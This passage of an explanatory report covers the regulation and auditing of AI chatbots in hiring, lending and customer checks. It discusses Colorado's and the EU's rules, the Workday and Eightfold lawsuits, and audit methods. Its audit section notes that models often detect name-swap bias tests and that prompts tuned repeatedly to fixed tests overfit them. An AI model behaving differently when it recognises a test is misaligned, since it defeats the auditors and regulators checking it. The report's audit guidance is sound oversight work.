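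Colorado's new rights largely exclude customer checks. The act exempts technology used for anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance and fraud prevention. It doesn't exempt banks in general, and the August draft of the rules counts checking accounts as a financial service. A Coloradan could therefore get an explanation if a bank's chatbot recommended closing her account because of repeated overdrafts, but not if it did so because of a sanctions alert.

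If a bank uses a chatbot to write refusal letters and gives it the whole customer file, the letter could mention a suspicion report. The bank should keep any trace of such reports out of the prompt rather than rely on instructing the model to keep them secret.

### Correcting the record

In 2011, a car dealer in California refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because his credit report included an alert that his name might match one on the US sanctions list. TransUnion, the credit agency that supplied the report, had compared only first and last names. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that 1,853 people with similar alerts could sue TransUnion for failing to take reasonable care with accuracy, because it had sent their alerts to businesses. The other 6,332 people in the case could not sue over this failure, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files.

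The case shows both the strength and the limits of US law on correction, although it did not involve a chatbot. When a person disputes an entry in a consumer report, the reporting agency must investigate, usually within 30 days. But if a bank's own chatbot confuses a customer with someone else, there may be no outside report to dispute.

Colorado will let people correct inaccurate personal data that a system used in an unfavourable decision. The right excludes opinions, predictions and scores. For example, an applicant will be able to correct a wrong employment date but not a suitability score, even if the score is unreasonable.

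What an applicant can correct depends on what the deployer stores. Suppose a model overlooks a backend engineer's SQL experience. If the employer keeps a checklist that records "no SQL experience in the résumé", she can point to the line in her résumé that shows otherwise. If it keeps only a score, she has nothing specific to correct. She would have the same problem if a chatbot relied on something it had supposedly learned about her in training, because the deployer would have no record of the source.

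According to Crenshaw, the October draft would at least require deployers to give people a system's final score, rank or recommendation on request, because it treats these as personal data. The Chamber wants to limit disclosure to categories of the underlying data, because it fears that people could use their scores to work out how a model operates and defeat fraud controls. A single score reveals very little about a model, so the concern is more convincing where someone can submit many applications with small changes and compare the results.

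The draft also requires deployers to name each source of personal data, including individual data brokers. If a deployer doesn't hold the relevant data, it has 15 days to list the third parties that do. The Chamber calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers. But an applicant who learns only that a mistake came from "public records" doesn't know whom to ask for a correction.

Correcting a fact doesn't automatically change the decision. The deployer has to decide again, and if a chatbot gives a different verdict on one rerun, that could be because of the correction or because the model's answers vary between runs. Comparing repeated runs on the original and corrected files would show which, if the same version of the model is still available.

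### Asking a person to decide again

Neither ECOA nor the FCRA gives a refused applicant the right to have a person reconsider the decision. The GDPR gives that right for many fully automated decisions. When a company relies on consent or the needs of a contract to justify such a decision, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their side of the case and contest the result.

Colorado's version applies even if a person made the original decision with a model's help. The reviewer must have training, the authority to overturn the decision, and knowledge of what the system is for, its important limitations and the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and may not default to the system's output.

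This definition assumes that someone can identify the main factors, which is difficult when explanations are unreliable. The largest weakness is that the deployer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". A large employer that rejects thousands of applicants may argue that it can't afford to reconsider them all. Crenshaw complains that the October draft is more prescriptive about human review than the statute.

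In California, a business must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a person who can overturn it. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that employers use solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, provided the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception would need evidence that its chatbot can tell stronger candidates from weaker ones, which would be hard to get for some of the models Castleman and colleagues tested.

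A company can avoid the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions by giving a person a real role in them. But for customer checks, Article 76(5) of the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will require a person to play a meaningful part in the decision whether or not the customer complains, and the customer will still be able to challenge it.

The reviewer of an appeal should compare the applicant's documents with the written rule, not run the file through the model again. If there is no written rule, the organisation has to write one first. If the model approves an applicant in four runs out of ten, rerunning it gives her a 40% chance of winning her appeal even though nothing about her case has changed. Another applicant with the same file who didn't appeal would stay rejected.

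Reproducing the original decision still helps to show what went wrong and whether it affected other people. Colorado requires deployers to keep records for at least three years, but only those reasonably necessary to show that they complied. The statute gives version identifiers as an example but doesn't list the prompt or the model's full answer. A deployer could meet the notice requirements and still be unable to reconstruct the decision an applicant is challenging.

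### The court challenge in Colorado

Colorado's law may not be enforceable when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 law that the AI company xAI challenged in federal court in April 2026, arguing among other things that designing a model is protected speech. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law.

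Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement of the state's AI Act, and the court made the agreement an order. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* quotes the order, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. The attorney general cannot act on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block enforcement. So even if xAI loses, deployers may never face penalties for violations before that date.

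The new law dropped the duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination that xAI's complaint centred on. According to National Law Review, this made many of the company's claims moot. But the case hadn't ended by October, when *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended.

Once enforcement begins, each violation can bring a fine of up to $20,000. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a deployer 60 days to fix a problem first, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office announced with the October draft that it would initially concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Applicants can't sue under the new law, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it. They keep any right to sue under existing discrimination laws.

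## Who is responsible for the decision

A rejected applicant who sues under discrimination law has to choose a defendant. Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, a vendor builds a résumé-screening tool on it, an employer buys the tool, and a recruiter acts on its scores. The developer never saw the job description, the vendor didn't choose the cutoff score, and the employer doesn't know how the model works.

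The employer is the most obvious defendant because it made the decision, and using software doesn't excuse it. The law is less settled for the companies that supplied the software, and the EU and Colorado treat them differently.

### A lender that writes its own prompt

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system and offers or uses it under its own name. If the system is high-risk, the provider has most of the duties. It must manage risks, test accuracy, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements. The deployer mainly has to use the system properly, assign competent people to oversee it and inform those affected.

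A deployer can become a provider under Article 25. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if a company puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

A hypothetical lender subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and prompts it to read a consumer's application, judge her creditworthiness and answer "approve" or "refuse". Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, even if an underwriter confirms each answer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk".

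Whether the lender has changed the chatbot's purpose depends on what the developer intended it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, base this on everything the developer has written about the product, including contracts, usage policies and advertising. If these materials present the chatbot as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many developers explicitly advertise their general-purpose products for areas such as recruitment.

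On this reading, the lender's position depends on the developer's marketing.

| How the developer presents the chatbot | Provider of the credit system | Help the developer owes the lender under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for almost anything, with no consistent exclusion | Developer | Not applicable, because the lender is only a deployer |
| High-risk uses excluded in the terms but promoted in advertising | Developer | Not applicable, for the same reason |
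| High-risk uses clearly excluded everywhere | Lender | None |

The last case is the worst for the lender. Normally, a company that becomes a provider through Article 25 can demand help from the original provider, including technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing. But the original provider doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The lender would then have to document, on its own, a model it can't inspect.

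Article 25(4) may give the lender another way to get help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. It has no exception for suppliers that have prohibited high-risk uses, but it is unclear how this fits with the exemption in Article 25(2). A developer that has banned credit decisions is also unlikely to sign an agreement to support them.

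The Commission's guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts even when final. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which were still in progress in June according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. Those guidelines will have to deal with long supply chains, which CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes are often far more complex than the roles in the act. For example, a consultant might write the lender's prompt and a software company might host the application.

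A lender that builds its own application around a model, instead of using a finished chatbot, would probably be the provider of that application from the start. The model's developer would keep its separate duties for the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a system and the model inside it can have different providers.

These duties apply from December 2027, but much of the technical guidance is missing. By October 2026, only one of the planned European standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The lender could avoid most of these duties by using the chatbot only to copy income figures from payslips, because the act exempts narrow procedural tasks, but it would need to check that its use qualifies.

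### Relative fault in Colorado

The same lender would probably not count as a developer in Colorado. The state's Senate Bill 26-189 treats a company as a developer if it deliberately changes a system into one for consequential decisions. But it exempts companies that develop and use a system for internal purposes and don't make it available to others for such decisions. The lender would be only a deployer, with the duties to applicants described in the previous section.

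The bill also requires courts to divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault when someone sues under the state's discrimination laws. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and finds an employer 70% at fault and the vendor of its screening tool 30%. The employer would owe $70,000 and the vendor $30,000, unless existing law allows the applicant to collect the full amount from either.

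A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The output must also have materially influenced the decision. If an employer ranks applicants with a chatbot sold for drafting emails, the developer therefore has a strong defence, but it loses that defence if it advertised the chatbot for shortlisting.

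From January 2027, the bill requires developers to tell deployers about intended and inappropriate uses, known limitations, the kinds of training data, and how to monitor and review the system's output. They must also give notice of updates that are likely to affect performance. These duties cover only uses for which someone marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system. The bill doesn't settle whether a contract that permits any lawful business use is broad enough to include hiring.

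When a vendor builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the model is a component of the tool. The model's developer has no duties as a developer of that component if the vendor integrated it without the developer's actual knowledge. This protects a developer with millions of customers, but it also gives the developer a reason not to ask what its customers are building. The EU's draft guidelines instead give developers a reason to ask, because a developer that ignores a foreseeable high-risk use may become responsible for it.

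Under the bill, a contract clause is void if it makes one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions. For example, a vendor that sold a biased screening tool could not require the employer to pay the vendor's share of the damages. The rule has an exception for developers that met their documentation duties and never intended the system for such decisions, so the maker of a general-purpose model may still be able to enforce such a clause.

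### What developers' usage policies require

Developers also set their own conditions. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit and essential government services. Google's policy of December 2024 on prohibited uses of generative AI similarly bans unsupervised automated decisions that harm people's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires review by a qualified professional and disclosure of AI use in high-risk areas such as finance and employment. These requirements apply only to products that consumers use directly, so they may not cover an employer's internal screening. Developers revise such policies, and a deployer has to follow the version in force when it makes a decision.

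None of the three policies completely bans using a model in hiring or lending. In the EU, adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification. A policy that allows credit decisions as long as someone reviews them therefore probably doesn't exclude high-risk uses under the draft guidelines, so the developer could be the provider of a high-risk system. The developer could avoid this by banning credit decisions completely and removing them from its advertising, but any lender that ignored the ban would then take on the provider's duties.

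Such a policy also seems too weak to qualify for Colorado's exclusion for general chatbots, because it bans only unreviewed use in consequential decisions.

Little is publicly known about how developers enforce these rules against employers and lenders. Their public reports on misuse have mostly covered fraud, cyberattacks and propaganda. Enforcement would be difficult because the developer sees a résumé and a request for a score but not what happens next. A recruiter who reads the whole application and one who rejects everyone who scores below 70 can send identical prompts. The policies give applicants no obvious remedy, since the contract is between the developer and its customer.

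### Mobley v. Workday

The two most prominent US lawsuits against suppliers concern specialised hiring tools, not general-purpose models. In the older one, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to manage applications. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated.

Workday argued that it was not the employer. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent, meaning it acted on their behalf. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The degree of automation mattered to this ruling. She rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency.

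In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that shared evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged older applicants, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts in other regions have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's list of rulings in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

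In June, Lin also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed, even though some of the applicants live in other places. HR Dive reports that she did so because Workday has its headquarters in California and designed and maintains the tools there.

The next dispute is whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings Workday made on November 10, one opposing classes that could include millions of applicants and the other asking Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

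Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that didn't. This is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most job applications fail anyway, so the relevant comparison is between older and younger applicants' rejection rates, with and without the features. The applicants' expert hasn't made that comparison either. According to Workday, the data from the case don't include ages.

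### The credit-reporting suit against Eightfold

In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, the company behind Match Score, in a California state court. They argue that Eightfold gathers information about applicants and sells employers scores based on it, which makes the scores consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. This claim doesn't require them to prove discrimination. If a court agrees with them, applicants would have the right under the act to see and dispute their reports.

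### Which theories would reach a general-purpose model

| Theory | Vendor of a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent of the employer | Strong if the tool rejects or advances candidates | Weak if the developer only supplies a model |
| Disparate impact | Possible once the vendor counts as an agent | Possible only with a similar link to the employer |
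| California law | Possible if the vendor designs the tool there | Location alone doesn't make the developer responsible |
| Consumer report | Possible if the vendor compiles information and sells reports | Weak if the model only reads a résumé the employer supplies |

A vendor that builds a screening tool on a general-purpose model is in much the same position as Workday, because the agent theory depends on the work employers delegate, not on the technology. A developer that only provides access to a model is further removed from the decision, especially if its policy forbids unreviewed hiring decisions. The developer would be more exposed to liability if it sold a ready-made recruiting assistant that rejected candidates.

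Group claims against the developer would also be harder. Workday's features share a common design, although employers configure them. When each employer writes its own prompt, applicants would struggle to find evidence that applies to all of them, because a prompt's wording can change how a model treats the same candidates. Group claims against a single large employer that used one prompt for everyone would not have this problem.

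The argument that credit-reporting law covers a chatbot's developer is strongest when the chatbot searches the web and compiles a profile of the applicant. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the developer is in the business of supplying reports about people or only provides a tool that the employer uses to write one.

### Unforeseen uses and uninspectable models

Developers have good reason to resist responsibility for every decision. They can't test every combination of prompt, file and cutoff, and full liability could lead them to ban useful work, such as reading payslips. But they name hiring and lending in their own policies, so they can foresee these uses. They can at least test common ways of using a model for them and publish the results.

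Deployers can't see the training data or examine how the model reached an answer. Even a lawsuit may not produce the supplier's test results. Law360 reports that in June 2026 the court in the Workday case ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the company's bias-testing data. A deployer can still run its own files through the model and count the errors. Only the deployer has those files, the written rule and the later outcomes.

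A sensible division would therefore give each company responsibility for what it controls.

| Cause of the error | Who is best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| The model changes without notice | Developer |
| The instructions omit a known weakness | Developer or vendor |
| The tool's fixed cutoff rejects suitable people | Vendor |
| The file lacks verified income | Deployer |
| Nobody has defined the rule | Deployer |

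Colorado's relative-fault rule could produce roughly this result where the developer intended the use. The EU's approach is less flexible because it assigns all the provider's duties together, so a small lender could have to produce documentation that only the developer can write. It would help to give such lenders a right to technical information even when the developer has banned the use, but developers would then have to support customers who broke their rules.

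### When an employee uses a chatbot without approval

A recruiter with 300 applications can start screening them through a personal chatbot account in minutes, without telling anyone. US employers are generally responsible for what employees do as part of their jobs, so a policy against chatbots is unlikely to defeat an applicant's discrimination claim. The EU's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. An employer might argue that use it had forbidden was not under its authority, but this argument would be weak if managers knew about the practice and accepted the shortlists.

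The employer also has no contract with the developer for a recruiter's personal account, so it loses the protections it could have negotiated. It may get no notice of model changes and no access to the recruiter's prompts. EU data protection law normally requires the employer to have a contract with any company that processes applicants' data on its behalf, and a personal account doesn't provide one.

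A ban alone leaves the recruiter with the same 300 applications and deadline. The employer can reduce the temptation to use an unapproved chatbot by offering an approved tool that stores prompts and answers, and by stating which tasks are allowed, such as extracting dates, and which aren't, such as ranking people. It should also ask recruiters how they produced their shortlists. In the humanities case, the court treated ChatGPT's answers as the government's own even though the agency's acting chairman hadn't known about ChatGPT.

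## How to audit a model in its decision process

An auditor has to test the configured system, not the model alone. A developer's published scores can help a deployer choose a model, but they come from the developer's own prompts and test questions. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. A system that passes when it rates applicants one at a time could still fail when it ranks them side by side.

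The order of the tests matters because an early failure can make later tests pointless. For example, if a system invents missing incomes, an auditor has no reason to measure the racial gap in its decisions to the nearest percentage point.

### Freeze the configuration

The auditor first records everything that could change an answer: the exact model version, the prompt, the settings, the software that prepares the files, the cutoffs and any code that acts on the result. Nobody changes any of this until the audit is over. The auditor also writes down the rule the system is supposed to apply and the results that count as a pass, with separate limits for each kind of error, because a bank might accept many false alerts but almost no false clears.

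Even when the pass mark is fixed in advance, someone has to read a sample of the test cases to check for errors. Huyut found that a bug in the invented customers' birth dates had reversed a safety result. Castleman and colleagues checked 80 of their generated résumé pairs by hand and removed four with errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary. They also dropped pairs that differed by fewer than 120 characters. These corrections changed each model's score by at most 3 percentage points, which is a good reason to trust the rest of their data.

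### Remove records and see whether the system abstains

Next, the auditor takes files with known correct outcomes and damages copies of them. For a lender whose rule depends on verified income, one copy might have no payslip, another might have a payslip cut off before the total, and a third might have someone else's payslip. The system should refer all three to a person. If it approves 38 of 100 files without payslips, rejects 22 and refers 40, it has decided 60 applications without the verified income that the rule requires.

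The auditor must run the same test on the complete files, because a system that referred everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The auditor should also follow each referral to the end of the pipeline, because the model may correctly flag that more information is needed while the next program reads only the verdict, a risk in Priest's complaint study.

Even a perfect result has limits. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a test of 300 files would still come out clean about 5% of the time. Setting the chance at 5% and solving for p gives a handy approximation:

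Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Trials without a failure | Error rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that it wrongly clears fewer than one in 1,000 listed people, a bank needs to test about 3,000 of them without wrongly clearing any. If three of 300 test files fail, the observed failure rate is 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The test files also have to differ from one another and resemble real ones, because running one file 300 times shows only how the system treats that file.

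### Test pairs with a known better case

A system that abstains correctly may still choose badly when it has all the facts. The pairs that Castleman and colleagues used to measure validity (see "How models judge job applications") are a good way for an employer to test this, because the method works with the employer's own job descriptions and needs no hiring records. The employer can also build new pairs from new vacancies, so the model can't have seen them in training.

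The same method works for lending and customer checks. A lender can copy an applicant's file and raise the debts until the payments exceed its limit. A bank can change a customer's birth date so that it conflicts with the sanctions list. Many of the test cases should be borderline. Otherwise, a system that handles only obvious cases will look better in the test than in use.

An employer can also use the pairs to check whether the system's mistakes harm one group more than another. Castleman and colleagues call it over-assessment when a screener fails to prefer the stronger candidate, either by choosing the weaker one or by declining to choose. The employer can compare how often this happens when the stronger candidate has a woman's name and when the stronger candidate has a man's name. If the rates are 8% and 3%, strong women lose out more often than strong men.

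### Vary the order, the wording and the run

The auditor then reruns unchanged files to measure how much the answers vary on their own. If 15 of 500 verdicts change on a rerun and 60 change when the résumés appear in reverse order, order clearly matters. Without the rerun, the auditor wouldn't know how many of the 60 changes to attribute to the order. The auditor can use the same comparison to test the effect of rewording the prompt, the application or both.

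An auditor comparing several groups needs as many reruns as there are groups. With six groups, the auditor needs the spread across six runs, a correction that Morla and colleagues made to their own draft. They also used a randomisation test, in which a program shuffles the group labels within each set of matched applications, recalculates the differences, and repeats this thousands of times. If the real labels produce a stronger pattern than 95% of the shuffles, chance is an unlikely explanation.

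The two checks can disagree. In two of Morla's tests, the groups' scores differed by more than the noise, but no group consistently did better. In four hiring tests, the groups had a consistent order, but their scores differed by no more than the noise. An auditor who ran only one check would have missed some of these differences, though Morla and colleagues put little weight on the first two results because the noise estimates were unstable.

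They also controlled for prompt length. Asking a model to reason before deciding makes the prompt longer, which might itself affect the answer, so they tested a prompt with a similar amount of added text but no request to reason. Their software costs less than $10 per model to run, so cost is a poor reason to skip these tests.

### Compare groups and plant a disparity

Group comparisons need far more cases than most people expect. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of separate applicants needed in each group is approximately

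n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap (its power) and a 5% risk of reporting a gap when there is none. For rates of 50% and 48%, the bracket is 0.4996 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so each group needs about 9,800 applicants.

| Approval rates | Gap, in points | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 10 | 385 |
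| 50% and 45% | 5 | 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 2 | 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 1 | 39,200 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. A small employer won't have 9,800 real applicants from each group, so a finding of "no significant difference" in its own records is very weak evidence that no gap exists.

Matched pairs are much more efficient because each application serves as its own comparison. To detect a 2-point gap, an auditor needs about 980 pairs if changing the name changes the verdict in 5% of them, and about 1,960 if it does so in 10%. The pairs should come from many different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 profiles in each field and acknowledge that this is a small base for conclusions about other profiles.

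To test whether the analysis can detect a disparity, the auditor copies the results, changes some of one group's approvals to refusals to create a 2-point gap, and runs the analysis again. If it detects the planted gap in only four of ten attempts, the original finding of no disparity is weak evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran also ran the opposite check, a placebo test that compared arbitrary groups, so any difference it found was a false alarm. They then repeated the analysis, leaving out one name or profile at a time, to see whether any single one was responsible for the result.

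Models often detect a bias test when applications differ only in the applicant's name, so the auditor should mix the test cases with ordinary applications of varying quality. Other signals, such as dialect or career gaps, need separate tests.

### Check the reasons and log every step

To check the model's stated reasons, someone who hasn't seen the verdicts takes a sample of cases and compares each factual claim in the reasons with the case file. The auditor then changes the facts the model cited and reruns the cases, as in the earlier car loan example. The sample should include reversed decisions and cases near the cutoff, because Roy and colleagues' results and the variation between runs suggest that problems will be most common there.

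None of this is possible later unless the deployer stores the file, the retrieved passages, the full prompt, the model version, the settings and the complete answer. The deployer should also keep any intermediate scores or notes the system produced, the reviewer's changes and the final outcome.

A model's intermediate notes can reveal problems that the outcomes don't. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated hiring committees in which several copies of a model played roles such as recruiter and technical lead. They altered real, anonymised CVs, for example by adding a career gap, and stored 311,494 records of the committees' assessments, arguments, scores, votes and requests for further investigation. The models expressed more suspicion about candidates with career gaps and made more sceptical requests about them, even when the hiring rates stayed close.

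Zhao and colleagues put their measures on a single scale and found that the disadvantages during the process were 2.7 to 4.7 times as large as those in the outcomes. The exact ratio depends on how they built the scale, and they identified suspicion partly by counting keywords. Still, the notes matter if a recruiter reads them, and an investigation could delay an application. With new instructions to address these problems, such as requiring job-related evidence before treating a gap as a risk, the total disadvantage fell by 72.3%, while the hiring rate changed by only 1.86 percentage points.

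### Rerun the audit after any change

Before switching to a new model version, prompt, cutoff or application form, the deployer can run the old and new systems on a fixed set of test files. Suppose the new system changes 40 of 1,000 verdicts, correcting 30 mistakes and making 10 new ones. It is more accurate overall, but if eight of the 10 new mistakes affect applicants with foreign qualifications, the deployer should fix that problem before switching.

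A deployer can detect changes that the supplier didn't announce by sending the model the same small set of files each day, provided the deployer already knows how much the answers normally vary. The deployer also needs new test files from time to time, because developers who keep revising a prompt to pass the same tests will fit it to those tests.

### New York City's impact ratios

The best-known legal audit of hiring software requires much less than this. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor examine certain automated hiring tools every year and publish a summary. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. A recruiter who treats a chatbot's score as one factor among several may fall outside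 the law.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

Impact ratio = (a group's selection rate) ÷ (the highest selection rate of any group)

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing guideline of US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool is exactly at the threshold, and advancing one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

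The ratio doesn't account for how many people were assessed. If a tool advances five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but advancing one more woman would raise it to 0.8. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool advances 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is high, at 0.92, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

For tools that give scores, the legal test compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers use the median as a cutoff. In a hypothetical case, 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

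### What reviews of the law found

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including reports from only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. But the researchers could identify a 2024 counterpart for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

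At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. These low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing, which can greatly affect the results. If 40 of 100 women advance and the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown, the women's true selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 120 to 60 ÷ 120, depending on the sex of those 20 and whether they advanced. If men's rate is 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the known ones, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

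The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own hiring data. It also allows artificial test data when there isn't enough real data. One audit used randomly generated applicant scores, which provide no information about the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they wrote. A later review by the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, helps explain why. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city hotline never reached the department. The department found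 one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner known for aggressive enforcement. The paper advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

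Federal policy is moving away from the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The department says they pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer could be liable for unequal results regardless of intent. The EEOC plans to withdraw its guidance on how to justify a selection method that produces such results. National Law Review reports that the agency had projected final action for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

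Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that liability for unequal results would outlast the guidelines. Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, quotes experts who advise employers to keep checking for unequal results. New York City's requirement comes from city law, so it doesn't depend on the federal guidelines.

### Good ratios and bad choices

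An impact ratio of 1 shows only that a tool selects groups at equal rates. In the invented example below, 200 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. Each tool selects 100 men and 100 women, so each has an impact ratio of 1.

| Tool | Qualified men selected | Unqualified men selected | Qualified women selected | Unqualified women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everyone fairly well | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
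| Chooses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Judges men well and women at random | 80 | 20 | 50 | 50 |

The random tool wastes half the interviews. The tool in the last row also treats women unfairly, because it rejects 50 of the 100 qualified women but only 20 of the 100 qualified men. An audit under Local Law 144 would give all three tools the same result, but testing them on pairs of candidates in which one is known to be better would tell them apart.

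### Model validation in banks

Banks have a longer tradition of testing the models they use. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes three parts of validation. Reviewers examine whether the model's design, assumptions and data suit its purpose (conceptual soundness), compare its output with what later happened (outcomes analysis), and keep checking whether it still works as products, customers and markets change (ongoing monitoring). The reviewers need expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get the model changed.

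A reviewer can examine every weight in a credit scorecard and compare predicted with actual defaults, but a bank can't examine a chatbot's design in the same way. The guidance says that for some models, comparison with others may be more practical, and that suppliers may not hand over their code or data. It still calls for the bank to validate what it buys and monitor the results.

But the new guidance doesn't apply to chatbots. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published it as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from its scope. According to a footnote in the guidance, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

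A bank that uses an ordinary statistical score has detailed guidance on good practice to follow, but one that lets a chatbot score borrowers has to choose its own tests. If a chatbot extracts incomes from payslips and a fitted model turns them into a score, the guidance covers the model but, on a plain reading, not the chatbot. The bank should test both, because even a well-validated model will produce a wrong score if the income is wrong.

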